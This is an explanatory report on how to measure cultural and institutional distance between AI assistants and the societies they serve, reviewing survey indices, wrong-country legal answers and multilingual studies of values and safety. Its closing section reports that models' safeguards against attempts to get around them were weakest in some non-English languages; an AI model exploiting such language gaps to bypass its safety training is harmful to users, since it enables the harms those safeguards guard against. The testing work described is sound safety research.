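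Liew and colleagues suggest that CFst hides a single large difference by averaging it with many small ones, while a classifier relies on that difference. In half of the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question for the classifier was whether the person had ever signed a petition. In comparisons with China, it was usually about religion, which would explain the result for Malaysia. Faulty data can also mislead a classifier. If one country's answers to a question were missing or wrongly coded, the model could use that alone to tell the two countries apart. Liew and colleagues left out questions with too many missing answers, but they warn that cleaning such data is slow.

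Petition signing is a poor predictor of value misfit in an assistant, so CFst's averaging seems preferable for this purpose, though that doesn't prove its result for India is right. Both indices correctly summarize the same kind of survey answers, so survey data alone can't show which one better predicts misfit. That would require measuring how well models actually serve Indians and Peruvians. Until someone does, the cautious approach is to treat a country as distant if either index rates it as distant.

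The accuracy figures are also very close to the maximum. Random guessing would score 0.5, and all 59 countries fall in roughly the top fifth of the range from 0.5 to 1. They score this high because small differences add up over many questions. Suppose that on each of 189 unrelated questions, 55% of people say yes in one country and 45% in the other. CFst would be 0.01, a smaller distance than that between Canada and the United States, yet a classifier that counted the yes answers would guess nationality correctly about 92% of the time. Real survey answers overlap a good deal with one another, so a classifier needs somewhat larger gaps than this. Even so, an accuracy of 95% doesn't mean that Americans and foreigners disagree about most things, and most of the variation in values could still lie within countries.

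Using fewer questions reduces the ceiling problem but makes the choice of questions matter more. Liew and colleagues repeated the exercise for three countries with only ten questions about personal values, such as the importance of being rich or having a good time. The accuracy was 0.73 for the United States and Japan, 0.75 for the United States and China, and 0.82 for Japan and China. On CFst, by contrast, China is farther from the United States (0.150) than from Japan (0.118).

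The classifier's real advantage is that it shows which questions separate two countries. Belief in hell mattered mostly in comparisons between the United States and other WEIRD countries, such as Germany and Sweden. The acceptability of homosexuality mattered for Georgia and Zimbabwe, men's priority for scarce jobs for Algeria and Egypt, and private ownership of business for Russia and Poland. A test team could use a list like this to decide what to ask an assistant about first, but would need further analysis to learn which way each country differs.

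### Genes and languages as stand-ins

Economists often use genetic or linguistic distance as a proxy for cultural distance, partly because such data exist for countries that no value survey covers. Both are poor proxies for cultural distance from the United States. Genetic distance has a correlation of about 0.2 with CFst, depending on how one treats countries with several ethnic groups. The correlation for linguistic distance is 0.14 by one method and −0.17 by another, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

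Genetic distance can be a misleading proxy for cultural distance. Hong Kong's people are about 40 times closer genetically to the Chinese population than to the British one, but after a century and a half of British rule the city is culturally similar to both. Linguistic distance is a better proxy in principle, because people who share a language can share books, films and arguments. But a family tree of languages can't distinguish Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, because English is the main language in all four.

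Linguistic distance might still predict how well an AI system writes in a language far from English, but that wouldn't mean it also predicts value misfit.

### Which country is the starting point

Shenkar (2001), in *Cultural Distance Revisited*, identified the hidden assumptions behind cultural distance and challenged its use in business research. Kogut later co-wrote a reply of sorts, *The making of a construct* (2018), which sorts the criticisms by whether they concern the concept, the algorithm or the data. Adding a square root can correct the algorithm, and a new survey wave can replace old data, but criticisms of the concept apply to CFst and the classifier as much as to the index Shenkar criticized.

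One criticism of cultural distance is that it is symmetrical, while its effects often aren't. The United States is by definition as far from Egypt as Egypt is from the United States, but an American firm in Cairo faces different problems from an Egyptian firm in Chicago.

A student who has moved in with her boyfriend might ask an AI assistant whether to tell her parents. If a permissive model in a strict society advises her to tell them, she could lose her family's support. If a strict model in a permissive society urges her to marry first, she will probably dismiss the advice and close the app. The two models are equally far from their users but fail them in different ways. The strict model's failure could be just as serious if she asks about contraception and it lectures her.

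Zaheer, Schomaker and Nachum (2012), in *Distance without direction*, accept this criticism but want to keep the concept, which they think has "intrinsic value". They propose recording the direction of a difference as well as its size. An AI developer could do this by scoring a model separately for being too permissive and too strict on each topic. The result would no longer be a single number, so somebody would have to decide how to weigh excess strictness against excess permissiveness before ranking the countries.

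The choice of base country also affects what a distance measures. *Is Distance the Same Across Cultures?* (2014) proposes that the content of cultural distance is unique to each base country, and the figures from Muthukrishna and colleagues support this. Countries far from the United States tend to be less individualist (a correlation of −0.51). Countries far from China tend to plan less for the long term (−0.55), but distance from China is almost uncorrelated with individualism (−0.02). Results differ even between similar base countries: distances from the United States have a correlation of 0.94 with distances from Canada, but only 0.83 with distances from Great Britain. This makes the doubts about a model's reference population matter more, because a developer who picks the wrong base country gets a ranking built on partly different values.

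### Distance or just a different country

Harzing argues that cultural distance may explain nothing at all. She and Markus Pudelko reviewed over 90 studies of whether it affects how companies enter foreign markets. About a third found that companies seek more control over their operations in culturally distant countries, a third found that they accept less, and a third found no effect. Harzing and Pudelko attribute the conflicting results to the samples. Most of the studies covered companies from only one home country, or companies investing in only one host country, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of distance from the effects of the countries themselves.

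In Agarwal's 1994 data on 148 investments by American companies, joint ventures were more common in culturally distant countries, but largely because of Japan, where they made up over 80% of entries. In France and Italy, which are culturally farther from the United States than Canada and Britain are, joint ventures made up 13% of entries, compared with 14% in Canada and 20% in Britain. The pattern may reflect the difficulty of getting into Japanese distribution networks more than Japanese values.

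Harzing and Pudelko then collected their own data on over 800 subsidiaries from fifteen home and nine host countries. Cultural distance seemed to have an effect, but it explained very little once they controlled for which countries were involved. A more obvious possible explanation was whether the host country let foreigners buy local companies, which was correlated with cultural distance (0.49).

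Squaring the distance may explain some of the contradictions in this literature, as critics of the Kogut-Singh formula have argued, but probably not most of them. A squared distance still rises whenever the distance does, so squaring can obscure an effect but would seldom turn a positive effect into a negative one.

Research on AI has nearly the same design as the studies Harzing criticizes, with one base country, the United States, and many target societies. In that design, a country's distance from the United States is just another fact about the country, like its income or its rate of internet access, so the research can't show that distance itself causes the misfit. Separating the effect of distance from the effects of other country characteristics would require testing models with clearly different reference populations in the same set of countries. If distance matters, a model with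 Indonesian values should fail in countries culturally far from Indonesia, whatever their other characteristics. Researchers would have to train models for this purpose, because existing Chinese models turned out to be no closer to China than American ones.

### Old data, thresholds and weights

Companies using the Kogut-Singh index today rely on questionnaires that IBM staff filled in between 1967 and 1973. Shenkar's critique covers this too, since reusing an index for decades assumes that cultures don't change. The usual reply is that the distances between countries change more slowly than the countries themselves, and that a newer survey wave can correct for the rest. That works reasonably well for companies, but when the distance is between a society and an AI model, the model changes too, and much faster. A developer can replace a model several times in one year, and successive models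 from the same company have scored quite differently on value surveys.

Most studies also assume that each extra unit of distance adds the same amount of harm, but a threshold seems at least as plausible. An assistant that is slightly too informal with elders may cause no trouble until people find it rude, and a good deal of trouble after that. Harm may also sometimes fall as distance grows. A developer launching in Britain might skip local testing because Britain seems culturally close, and miss small problems that a careful team would have caught in Vietnam.

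Ranking countries by cultural distance still works if misfit rises only past a threshold, because the more distant country has at least as much misfit. The ranking can fail if misfit falls over some range as distance grows. Researchers who want to test for such a dip should first take the square root of the Kogut-Singh index, which is a squared distance. The usual test adds the square of the predictor to a regression, so using the index itself would fit the second and fourth powers of distance and leave out the first and third.

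The Kogut-Singh index weights its four dimensions equally. But countries with high power distance also tend to be low on individualism, so the index partly counts the same difference twice. A variant called the Mahalanobis distance corrects for such overlaps. CFst weights every question equally, so a topic counts for more if the survey asks more questions about it.

For an assistant, the sensible weights would depend on what people ask. Suppose country A has a CFst of 0.30 from the reference population on religion and 0.02 on family, and country B has 0.05 on religion and 0.20 on family. With equal weights, A is farther away, at 0.16 against 0.125. If four in five value-laden requests are about family, the averages become 0.076 for A and 0.17 for B, so B is farther away. Muthukrishna and colleagues built an online tool that calculates distances for separate subjects, though they advise having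 a theoretical reason for picking one. A developer could find a reason in logs of what people ask in countries where the assistant is already running. Weights based on those logs would still count a request about table manners as much as one about leaving a violent husband, unless they also reflected what is at stake.

### One number for a whole country

A national index assigns a single culture to everyone in a country, which distorts some countries more than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared regions within the four largest populations and found that the average CFst between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. Two Indian regions are therefore, on average, farther apart than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093).

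This may be partly why the two indices give different results for India, though nobody seems to have checked. It also means that a test in Delhi would be weak evidence about Tamil Nadu. The reply is that CFst can be calculated for any groups with survey data, including regions, age groups and social classes, so a developer could give India several rows in its table instead of one. Sample sizes limit how finely a country can be divided. Muthukrishna and colleagues included only regions with at least 100 respondents, and a national survey could easily include fewer than 100 people from a young, urban, English-speaking group of likely users.

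An assistant's users are also not a random sample of their country. If early users in Pakistan are mostly graduates in Karachi and Lahore, the national distance of 0.178 may overstate how far the model is from them, and that figure may become more accurate as the product spreads to the rest of the population. A launch could then go well for a year and have problems later, even if neither the model nor the country had changed.

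### When difference does no harm

Shenkar has moved steadily away from the last assumption, that difference causes trouble. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Links to seminal articles* describes a 2008 article in which he, Luo and Yeheskel proposed replacing "distance" with "friction", arguing that contact between cultures matters more than how far apart they are. However different two cultures are, there is no friction between them without contact.

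Shenkar, Tallman and colleagues (2020), in *National Culture and International Business*, call cultural distance "immensely popular but flawed" and propose to study the encounter itself, from before a deal begins until after it ends. In their framework, the encounter changes as it goes on, and its outcome can be good or bad depending on the circumstances. But *International Management as Management of Diversity* (2021) observes that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how distance creates liabilities or advantages.

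A difference between an AI system's values and those of the society around it can also help users. A gay man who wants to come out to his sister, for example, is better off with a model more tolerant than his neighbours.

Contact also varies by country for reasons unrelated to values. Norway (0.124) is closer to the United States than Vietnam is (0.182), but it could easily produce more value misfit if Norwegians mostly want to talk about their divorces and Vietnamese users mostly want help with code. Contact changes over time too, as Shenkar and colleagues emphasize. Some of the early friction goes away for people who keep using the assistant, as they learn to tell it about their family or their faith.

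Defenders of distance point out that anyone can look up a distance before a launch, whereas an encounter can be studied only after it happens. This is an advantage for a company considering forty countries, but a smaller one than it looks, because a developer can also learn something about contact in advance. Asking a few hundred people in each country what they would use an assistant for costs far less than close testing, and would show whether the country's distance reflects differences on subjects that are likely to come up.

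## Institutional distance and answers that assume the wrong country

The answers to many questions people ask an assistant depend more on their country's rules than on anyone's values. Someone claiming unemployment benefit, or asking how long a landlord can keep a deposit, needs the rules that apply where they live. Business researchers measure such differences between countries as institutional distance, which covers laws, public bodies, governance and accepted ways of doing things. It overlaps with cultural distance, but two countries whose people hold very similar values can still have quite different tax codes.

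### Rules, norms and shared understandings

Tatiana Kostova, who studies multinational companies, introduced the concept of institutional distance in the mid-1990s. She divided institutions into rules (what the law requires), norms (what people approve of) and shared understandings (what everyone takes for granted about how things are done). Cultural distance mostly covers the norms.

Suppose an employer hasn't paid a worker for two months. The rules determine whether she can complain to a labour inspectorate, and by when. Norms determine whether her colleagues will think her brave or disloyal if she does. She knows from shared understandings what people there do first, which may be to ask a cousin who knows the owner. An assistant could get any one of these wrong and the others right.

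Norms and shared understandings can also conflict. In some countries, nearly everyone thinks bribery is wrong yet knows that getting a building permit requires a bribe. A value survey would record the disapproval but could easily miss the practice.

Kostova measured institutional distance one issue at a time, starting with how companies manage quality, because two countries can be similar in one area and far apart in another. This would suit an AI developer, who could use separate distances for employment, housing and health. But it requires a new survey for each issue, and most later researchers instead used existing country ratings, such as the World Bank's governance indicators. Many also used Hofstede's culture scores to measure shared understandings, so their measure of institutional distance was partly a measure of cultural distance.

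### Nine distances between countries

Berry, Guillén and Zhou (2010), in *An institutional approach to cross-national distance*, proposed nine measures of distance between countries: economic, financial, political, administrative, cultural, demographic, knowledge, global connectedness and geographic. *2023 Update to Longitudinal Cross-National Distance Data* (Berry, Guillén and Zhou, 2023) lists their components. Political distance, for example, combines checks on policymaking, government spending, World Trade Organization membership, trade agreements and foreign investment. Administrative distance depends on whether two countries have a colonial tie and the same legal system, and on how far their people share a religion.

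To avoid double counting within a dimension, Berry and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(a,b)^2 = (a-b)\,C^{-1}(a-b)^T$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two countries' lists of figures, and $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each figure varies and how the figures vary together. Economic distance, for instance, includes both exports and imports as shares of GDP, and countries that export a lot usually import a lot. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.8 and one country is a standard deviation above another on both. The straight-line distance is 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is only 1.05, because both gaps mostly reflect the same difference in openness to trade. If the country is a standard deviation higher on exports but one lower on imports, the straight-line distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 3.16, because that combination is rare.

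The correction applies only within each dimension. A developer who adds political distance to administrative distance may still count some differences twice.

None of the nine distances covers the content of a country's tax, housing or employment law. The closest component is the legal system, but Berry and colleagues record only whether two countries share one. They have legal systems for 198 countries, but cultural data for only 67 in the most recent year, 2018.

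Berry and colleagues tested the distances on four kinds of decision by American companies expanding abroad, and found that their nine dimensions fitted the data better than Hofstede's scores alone. But because they studied only American companies, they could not separate the effect of distance from the effects of the host countries. Harzing raises this objection to research on cultural distance, and it seems to matter for institutions too. Differences in formal rules often appear to hurt companies' performance, but the effect is not significant in studies with several home and several host countries.

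### Laws that moved between countries

The question of whether imported rules fail where they do not fit is older than AI. According to *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, scholars of comparative law have since the 1970s studied "legal transplants," which are legal institutions that arose in one place and then moved to another, sometimes by force.

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, used data from 49 countries to study why legal institutions work better in some countries than in others. They compared an explanation based on the legal family a country's law belongs to (English, French, German or Scandinavian) with one based on how the country got its law. They expected the law to work better where a country had developed it internally, had adapted foreign law to its own conditions, or had a population that already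 knew the foreign law's basic principles.

How a country received its law mattered more than which legal family the law belonged to. In an earlier version of the paper, Pistor, Berkowitz and Richard (2000) estimated that legal institutions were about a third less effective in countries that had received foreign law without any of these advantages. How the law arrived affected economic development indirectly, through how well the legal institutions worked.

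The 2003 study by Berkowitz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. A country able to adapt a foreign code in the nineteenth century probably already had capable officials and lawyers, who would have helped its courts anyway. Researchers also have to judge from history how receptive each country was, which is harder than looking up its legal family.

But if Berkowitz and colleagues are right that the way a country received its law matters more than its legal family, institutional distance leaves out the more important fact. Administrative distance roughly records legal family, so two countries with English law count as having the same legal system even if one adapted it and the other had it imposed.

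### Which country's rules a model assumes

An AI assistant can fail in a simpler way, by answering for the wrong country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules models use when a user doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics where the answer depends heavily on the country, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

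They gave the prompts to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no added instructions, with instructions to be helpful, direct and concise, and with instructions to give only one answer, its "single best response". This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual coder who could not see which model had written each answer recorded whether the answer used American rules, Chinese rules or another single country's rules, compared several countries, or stayed general.

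The table pools the seven models, with 420 answers in each row.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another single country or region | Several countries or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
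| Only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

The models' English-language answers were fairly careful until Wang and Suresh required a single answer, which tripled the share that used American rules. The same requirement barely changed the share of Chinese-language answers that used China's rules, which was already about half. So a company that builds a product on one of these models could make wrong-country answers much more common just by asking for one short answer, as it might for a voice assistant.

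A model's home country mattered much less than the language of the prompt. When limited to one answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules 81.1% of the time and the American models 69.6%. In Chinese, the American models used China's rules more often than the Chinese models did. All seven models leaned towards American rules in English and towards China's in Chinese under every instruction, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

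These percentages probably overstate how often real users get the wrong country's rules. The prompts are bare topics, whereas a real person might mention a city, a currency or a public body, and could correct the model. Some products can also see a user's location. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. Wang and Suresh did not measure whether anyone would believe or act on the answers. They also can't separate the effect of language from the effect of any hidden instructions the provider may have added.

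The Chinese prompts may also contain hints about the user's country. Wang and Suresh wrote them in simplified characters, which people use in mainland China but not generally in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The prompt about administrative appeals uses the name of a procedure in mainland law. China is a reasonable guess in these cases, and a better one than guessing that someone who writes in English is American.

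The coding looks sound. A second coder labelled 150 of the answers independently and agreed with 83.3% of the original labels.

A model gives a wrong-country answer when it treats one country as the normal case. It could know both the American and the Canadian tax codes perfectly and still apply the American one to a Canadian's question. This isn't exactly value misfit, because a tax bracket isn't a value. A developer should probably count such answers separately from advice that rests on unsuitable values.

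### Why near neighbours can be at risk

Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in the magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadians. Canada is the closest country to the United States on the cultural fixation index, and most of each country uses English common law. A developer who chose test countries by their cultural distance from the United States would test Canada last.

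The harm from wrong-country answers depends on how often the model assumes the wrong country, how often the right country's rules are different, and how much acting on the wrong rules hurts the user. Greater distance from the United States doesn't obviously increase the chance of a wrong assumption, and might reduce it. When a Canadian asks about income tax in English, little in the question points to Canada, whereas prompts in Chinese almost never got American rules. Similar rules don't help much either, because a tax deadline that is off by two weeks is still wrong. A Canadian may also be less likely to notice the mistake. Someone in Jakarta who is told to contact the Internal Revenue Service will probably realize that the answer is about another country, but a Canadian reading about home office deductions may not.

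American defaults also turn up in answers to real questions. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots in English, such as "When was the first child labor law passed?", and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An AI judge checked whether the answers defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to a country. This happened in 9.1% of answers without web search and 13.1% with it. Only Gemini improved significantly with search.

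The rate is well below the quarter or so that Wang and Suresh found in English under ordinary instructions, probably because many of the real questions, such as one asking for foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. Ceron and colleagues did not compare answers by the user's country, and an American default is fine for an American. Their results show that the default is common, but not whether it does more harm in distant countries.

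Even when a prompt names the place, models give worse answers for some places than for others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 requests for legal help on Reddit into short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models from late 2024 for the relevant law, and lawyers checked each model's summary against the provision it cited. The summaries contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the subsection next to the right one, but the rates of major errors rose in the same order, at 24%, 37% and 46%. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

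Los Angeles did best, as expected if distance from the United States matters. But distance doesn't explain why Sydney did worse than London. Marginal Revolution's *Measures of cultural distance* (2018) gives an early figure of 0.03 for Australia's cultural distance from the United States, slightly below the published figure for Great Britain. Three cities are too few to settle whether distance matters, and the gap between London and Sydney in overall errors is small enough to be due to chance.

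The results within Sydney are more informative. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited Australia's main employment law, which is national, but in all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales state law on renting a home. Both sets of answers are about the same city, so cultural or institutional distance between countries can't explain the difference. On employment questions, the models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

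Curran and colleagues suggest that the amount of text about a law explains these errors. California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million, so there are probably many more web pages about Californian law. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data. If they are right, a developer could learn more from a jurisdiction's population and the amount written about its laws than from an index of institutional distance.

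Differences in local rules can cause problems for AI systems even between neighbouring states. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had worked on eight AI systems in seven countries. One system writes lesson plans for Indian teachers, who must submit the plans to their supervisors. Telangana requires a different format from neighbouring Karnataka, and teachers would not use a plan in the wrong format, however good its content. An assistant for farmers uses only government documents in Andhra Pradesh, because that state promotes natural farming and opposes chemical methods. In Rajasthan, an assistant for health workers couldn't answer questions about a new payment to families with a baby girl until local experts added the scheme to its documents.

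Each of these failures had a specific cause and could be fixed easily by finding the local document and giving it to the system. For wrong-country answers, Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask where the user lives, or state at the start which country its answer covers. Too many questions would annoy people, and newcomers to a country may not know the right terms. But asking should help a Canadian as much as an Egyptian, so a developer doesn't need to rank countries by institutional distance before adding the question.

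### Advice that relies on police and courts

Advice can fail even when the model identifies the right country and law. Suppose a woman says where she lives and that her husband beats her, and the assistant correctly cites her country's law on domestic violence and tells her to go to the police. If the police there send such women home and tell their husbands, the advice has put her in more danger. This is value misfit because the advice assumes that people who have been wronged should go to the authorities, a norm that makes sense only where the authorities protect them.

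The size of the difference between institutions could well matter. A tenant who sues her landlord may lose a year if the court is slow, but she may lose her savings and her home if the court takes bribes from landlords. The same goes for advice to report a corrupt boss or ask child protection services for help. The transplant study found that similar laws can work much less well in some countries than in others, which gives some reason to expect this kind of failure. But it studied legal systems over long periods, not people following advice.

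Even so, distance may not be the right measure. Denmark usually ranks above the United States for the rule of law. An index that ignores direction would count this difference as a risk, although advice to go to the police or the courts probably works at least as well in Denmark. Recording the direction would solve the problem, but subtracting the American score from every country's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer could just look up how well each country's police and courts work.

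A national score would still hide large differences within a country. The police may help a shop owner and threaten a migrant on the same street, and a good law is little use to someone who lives a day's travel from the nearest court. For advice on a particular problem, a developer needs to know whether the institution the user would turn to can help that user.

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) ask a similar question about public bodies that adopt AI. They describe two AI tools in a large public education system. One screens young pupils' growth from photographs, and the other analyses their reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Both worked well enough technically but stalled before wider use. The team collected data and built an early model for the growth tool within two months, but getting approval and access at more schools took over six months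 longer. Before the reading tool could be used more widely, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigma and a formal route for referring children to help.

From these cases, Legara and colleagues drew up a checklist for a specific system in a specific institution. It covers whether the system fits the institution's approvals and daily work, suitable data are available, qualified people can review the results, funding will last beyond the pilot, and the legal position is clear. They deliberately don't turn the answers into a score, and two cases can't show that the checklist predicts failure. But much of it also applies to advice. For example, an assistant that tells a teacher to refer a child to a specialist helps only if a specialist can see the child.

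No study seems to have tested whether AI advice to use the police or the courts fails more often where those institutions are weak. Wang and Suresh recorded which country's rules a model assumed, and Curran and colleagues checked whether a model described the law correctly. Neither study measured what happened when people acted on the advice.

A direct test would give a model the same problems in perhaps twenty countries, naming the country each time. Local lawyers and caseworkers would judge what would probably happen to someone who took the advice. The sample should include several countries with stronger institutions than the United States, because if all the others were weaker, ranking them by institutional distance from the United States would give the same order as ranking them by weakness. If the advice worked as well in Denmark as in the United States and badly wherever courts were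 corrupt, the developer could ignore distance and use a rating of the courts to predict where advice would fail.

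## How models behave in different languages and when told the country

A Kenyan who wants to refuse her brother a loan can ask an assistant for help in Swahili or English, and may or may not mention that she lives in Kenya. In a table of national distances, the same row applies to her in every case. If the advice changes a lot with the language or the mention of Kenya, the misfit depends on the prompt as well as the society, and the developer needs to know the prompt's effect, which the table leaves out.

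A model may answer the same question differently in Swahili than in English for several reasons. It may misread the Swahili or write a clumsy reply. It may understand the question but give family duty more weight than it would in English. Its safety training may also work less well in Swahili, so that it helps with a harmful request it would have refused in English. Only the change in the weight given to family duty is a shift in values. Tests can easily mistake poor language skill for such a shift, because a model that misreads a question about duty will give answers that don't match anyone's values.

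### Does better language skill bring a better fit?

If poor language skill caused most of the misfit, models would fit local values better as their command of the language improved. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people about a topic and write down the replies. They never named a country, so the language was the only clue to who these people were. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, which gave a share in favour for every topic. Rystrøm and colleagues measured cultural fit as the rank correlation between these shares and the real ones in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

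They then used a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{fit}_i = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \beta\,\text{consistency}_i + \gamma_{\text{family, language}}\,\text{skill}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Skill is the model's average score on language benchmarks, and consistency is how well its answers on the same topic agreed with each other. The term $\alpha$ gives each model its own baseline, so that many measurements of one model don't count as independent evidence. The slope $\gamma$ is positive if higher skill goes with closer fit, and it can differ for each combination of model family and language.

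For Gemma, the slope was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was positive in English (0.11), indistinguishable from zero in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch (−0.19). Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill may help only until a model knows enough about the culture and can follow the task, after which other things matter more. This is plausible, but each slope comes from only three models, so one odd model could have produced the Dutch result.

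Consistency predicted fit much better than skill did, with a coefficient of 0.62. This is partly because noise in a set of answers lowers its correlation with anything, so a more consistent model can score higher without having values any closer to Danish ones. The best fit was only about 0.4.

In the same data, five of the six models leaned towards American values when they answered in Dutch, three did in Danish and none did in Portuguese. A shortage of text doesn't explain the difference between Dutch and Danish, because Dutch has several times as many speakers and more text online. Cultural distance doesn't obviously explain it either, since Denmark and the Netherlands are similar societies.

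### Moral verdicts in different languages

Differences between languages can be much larger on moral dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages, and a later revision includes models as recent as Gemma 4. In one of its four datasets, speakers of each language gave separate verdicts, so translation can't explain the differences. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the human majority, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

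This order doesn't follow the cultural fixation index, on which India is closer to the United States than China is. The very low Hindi score also seems to reflect failure at the task more than a coherent set of foreign values. A model that gave the same verdict on every dilemma would score about 0.33 if human verdicts were evenly split between yes and no. Scarce Hindi training text seems a more likely cause than cultural distance, though speakers of some languages may also have been more divided, which would make their majority verdicts harder to match.

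Farid and colleagues also had an AI judge classify the reasons their best model gave. The model most often reasoned from consequences in five of the six languages, including Arabic and Chinese, and from duty in Hindi. So switching languages often changed the verdict without changing how the model reasoned.

In an earlier study of far more languages, most models' misfit did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, all now old, on dilemmas in 107 languages about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. It compared the models' choices with about 40 million human ones. On a scale from 0 to 2.45, Llama 3.1 70B's misfit was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.58 in English.

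The number of people who speak a language is a poor measure of how much text exists in it, however, since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and relatively little writing online. Much of the misfit came from models making the same choice nearly every time on questions that divide people. GPT-4o mini, for example, always saved humans over pets. Jin and colleagues were partly measuring this rigidity, which has little to do with any one culture.

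The language in which a model reasons may matter more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a 2026 study of 13 models, separated the two by having models reason in English about Chinese questions and in Chinese about English ones. The verdict followed the language of the reasoning. The models gave more weight to equality when reasoning in English and to loyalty when reasoning in Chinese. An assistant that reasons in English about a Swahili question could therefore give the same verdict as it would if asked in English, however fluent its Swahili.

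Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models' judgments differ more between two languages when their speakers live under more different institutions. Where officials are corrupt, people may often write about bribes as a practical necessity, and a model prompted in their language might judge bribery more leniently. He had six leading models rate the acceptability of various acts in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali. For each pair of languages, he compared the average difference in ratings with how far apart the two language communities are on indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom.

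When the prompt openly described a failing institution, ratings differed no more between distant communities than between close ones. When the prompt left the state of the institutions unclear, the correlation between distance and difference in ratings was 0.16, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.52 after Powdthavee removed Chinese, whose ratings were almost the same as the Danish ones despite very different institutions. He argues that models answering in Chinese give largely Western moral views, but he decided to remove Chinese after seeing the data. Dropping the worst-fitting of nine languages will usually raise a correlation, and Powdthavee calls for a new test that excludes Chinese from the start.

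His planned comparison of the two kinds of prompt was significant (p = 0.036), but the test treated all 36 pairs as independent although they came from only nine languages. If the effect is real, it might even reduce misfit, because a model that judged bribes more leniently in Bengali than in Danish would be adapting, at least roughly, to its users' circumstances.

Language also affects a model's manner, which value surveys don't cover. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and was more rigorous in English and Russian, where it questioned assumptions and corrected details. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) adds that in Indonesian it carried out requests without flagging its own uncertainty. This could leave someone in Jakarta who asks about a medicine worse off, whatever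 Indonesians think about religion or authority. People may make different kinds of requests in different languages, which could account for some of the pattern.

### Safety behaviour in different languages

Several governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The test requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the replies were relevant and avoided enabling harm.

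On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The share was generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of it. Safeguards against attempts to get around the rules were the weakest, and at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

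The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these gaps. Models did worse in Mandarin and Japanese than in English, though both languages have plenty of text. Lack of text probably matters more for outright nonsense, which was most common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Cultural distance is an even less plausible explanation for the gaps, because the testers applied broadly the same safety standards everywhere. Nothing about Kenyan values would make a model more willing to help with a violent crime in Swahili. If developers train models to refuse mainly with English examples, the models could still have weak safeguards in a language with a lot of ordinary text.

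Culture affected how models worded refusals. They avoided a direct no in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where the testers considered it impolite. Local law affected what counted as harmful. The Canadian team, which tested Cantonese, found that one request meant to test copyright violations involved a T. S. Eliot poem already out of copyright in Canada. The team also found that the models were as likely to fail in English and succeed in Cantonese as the other way round.

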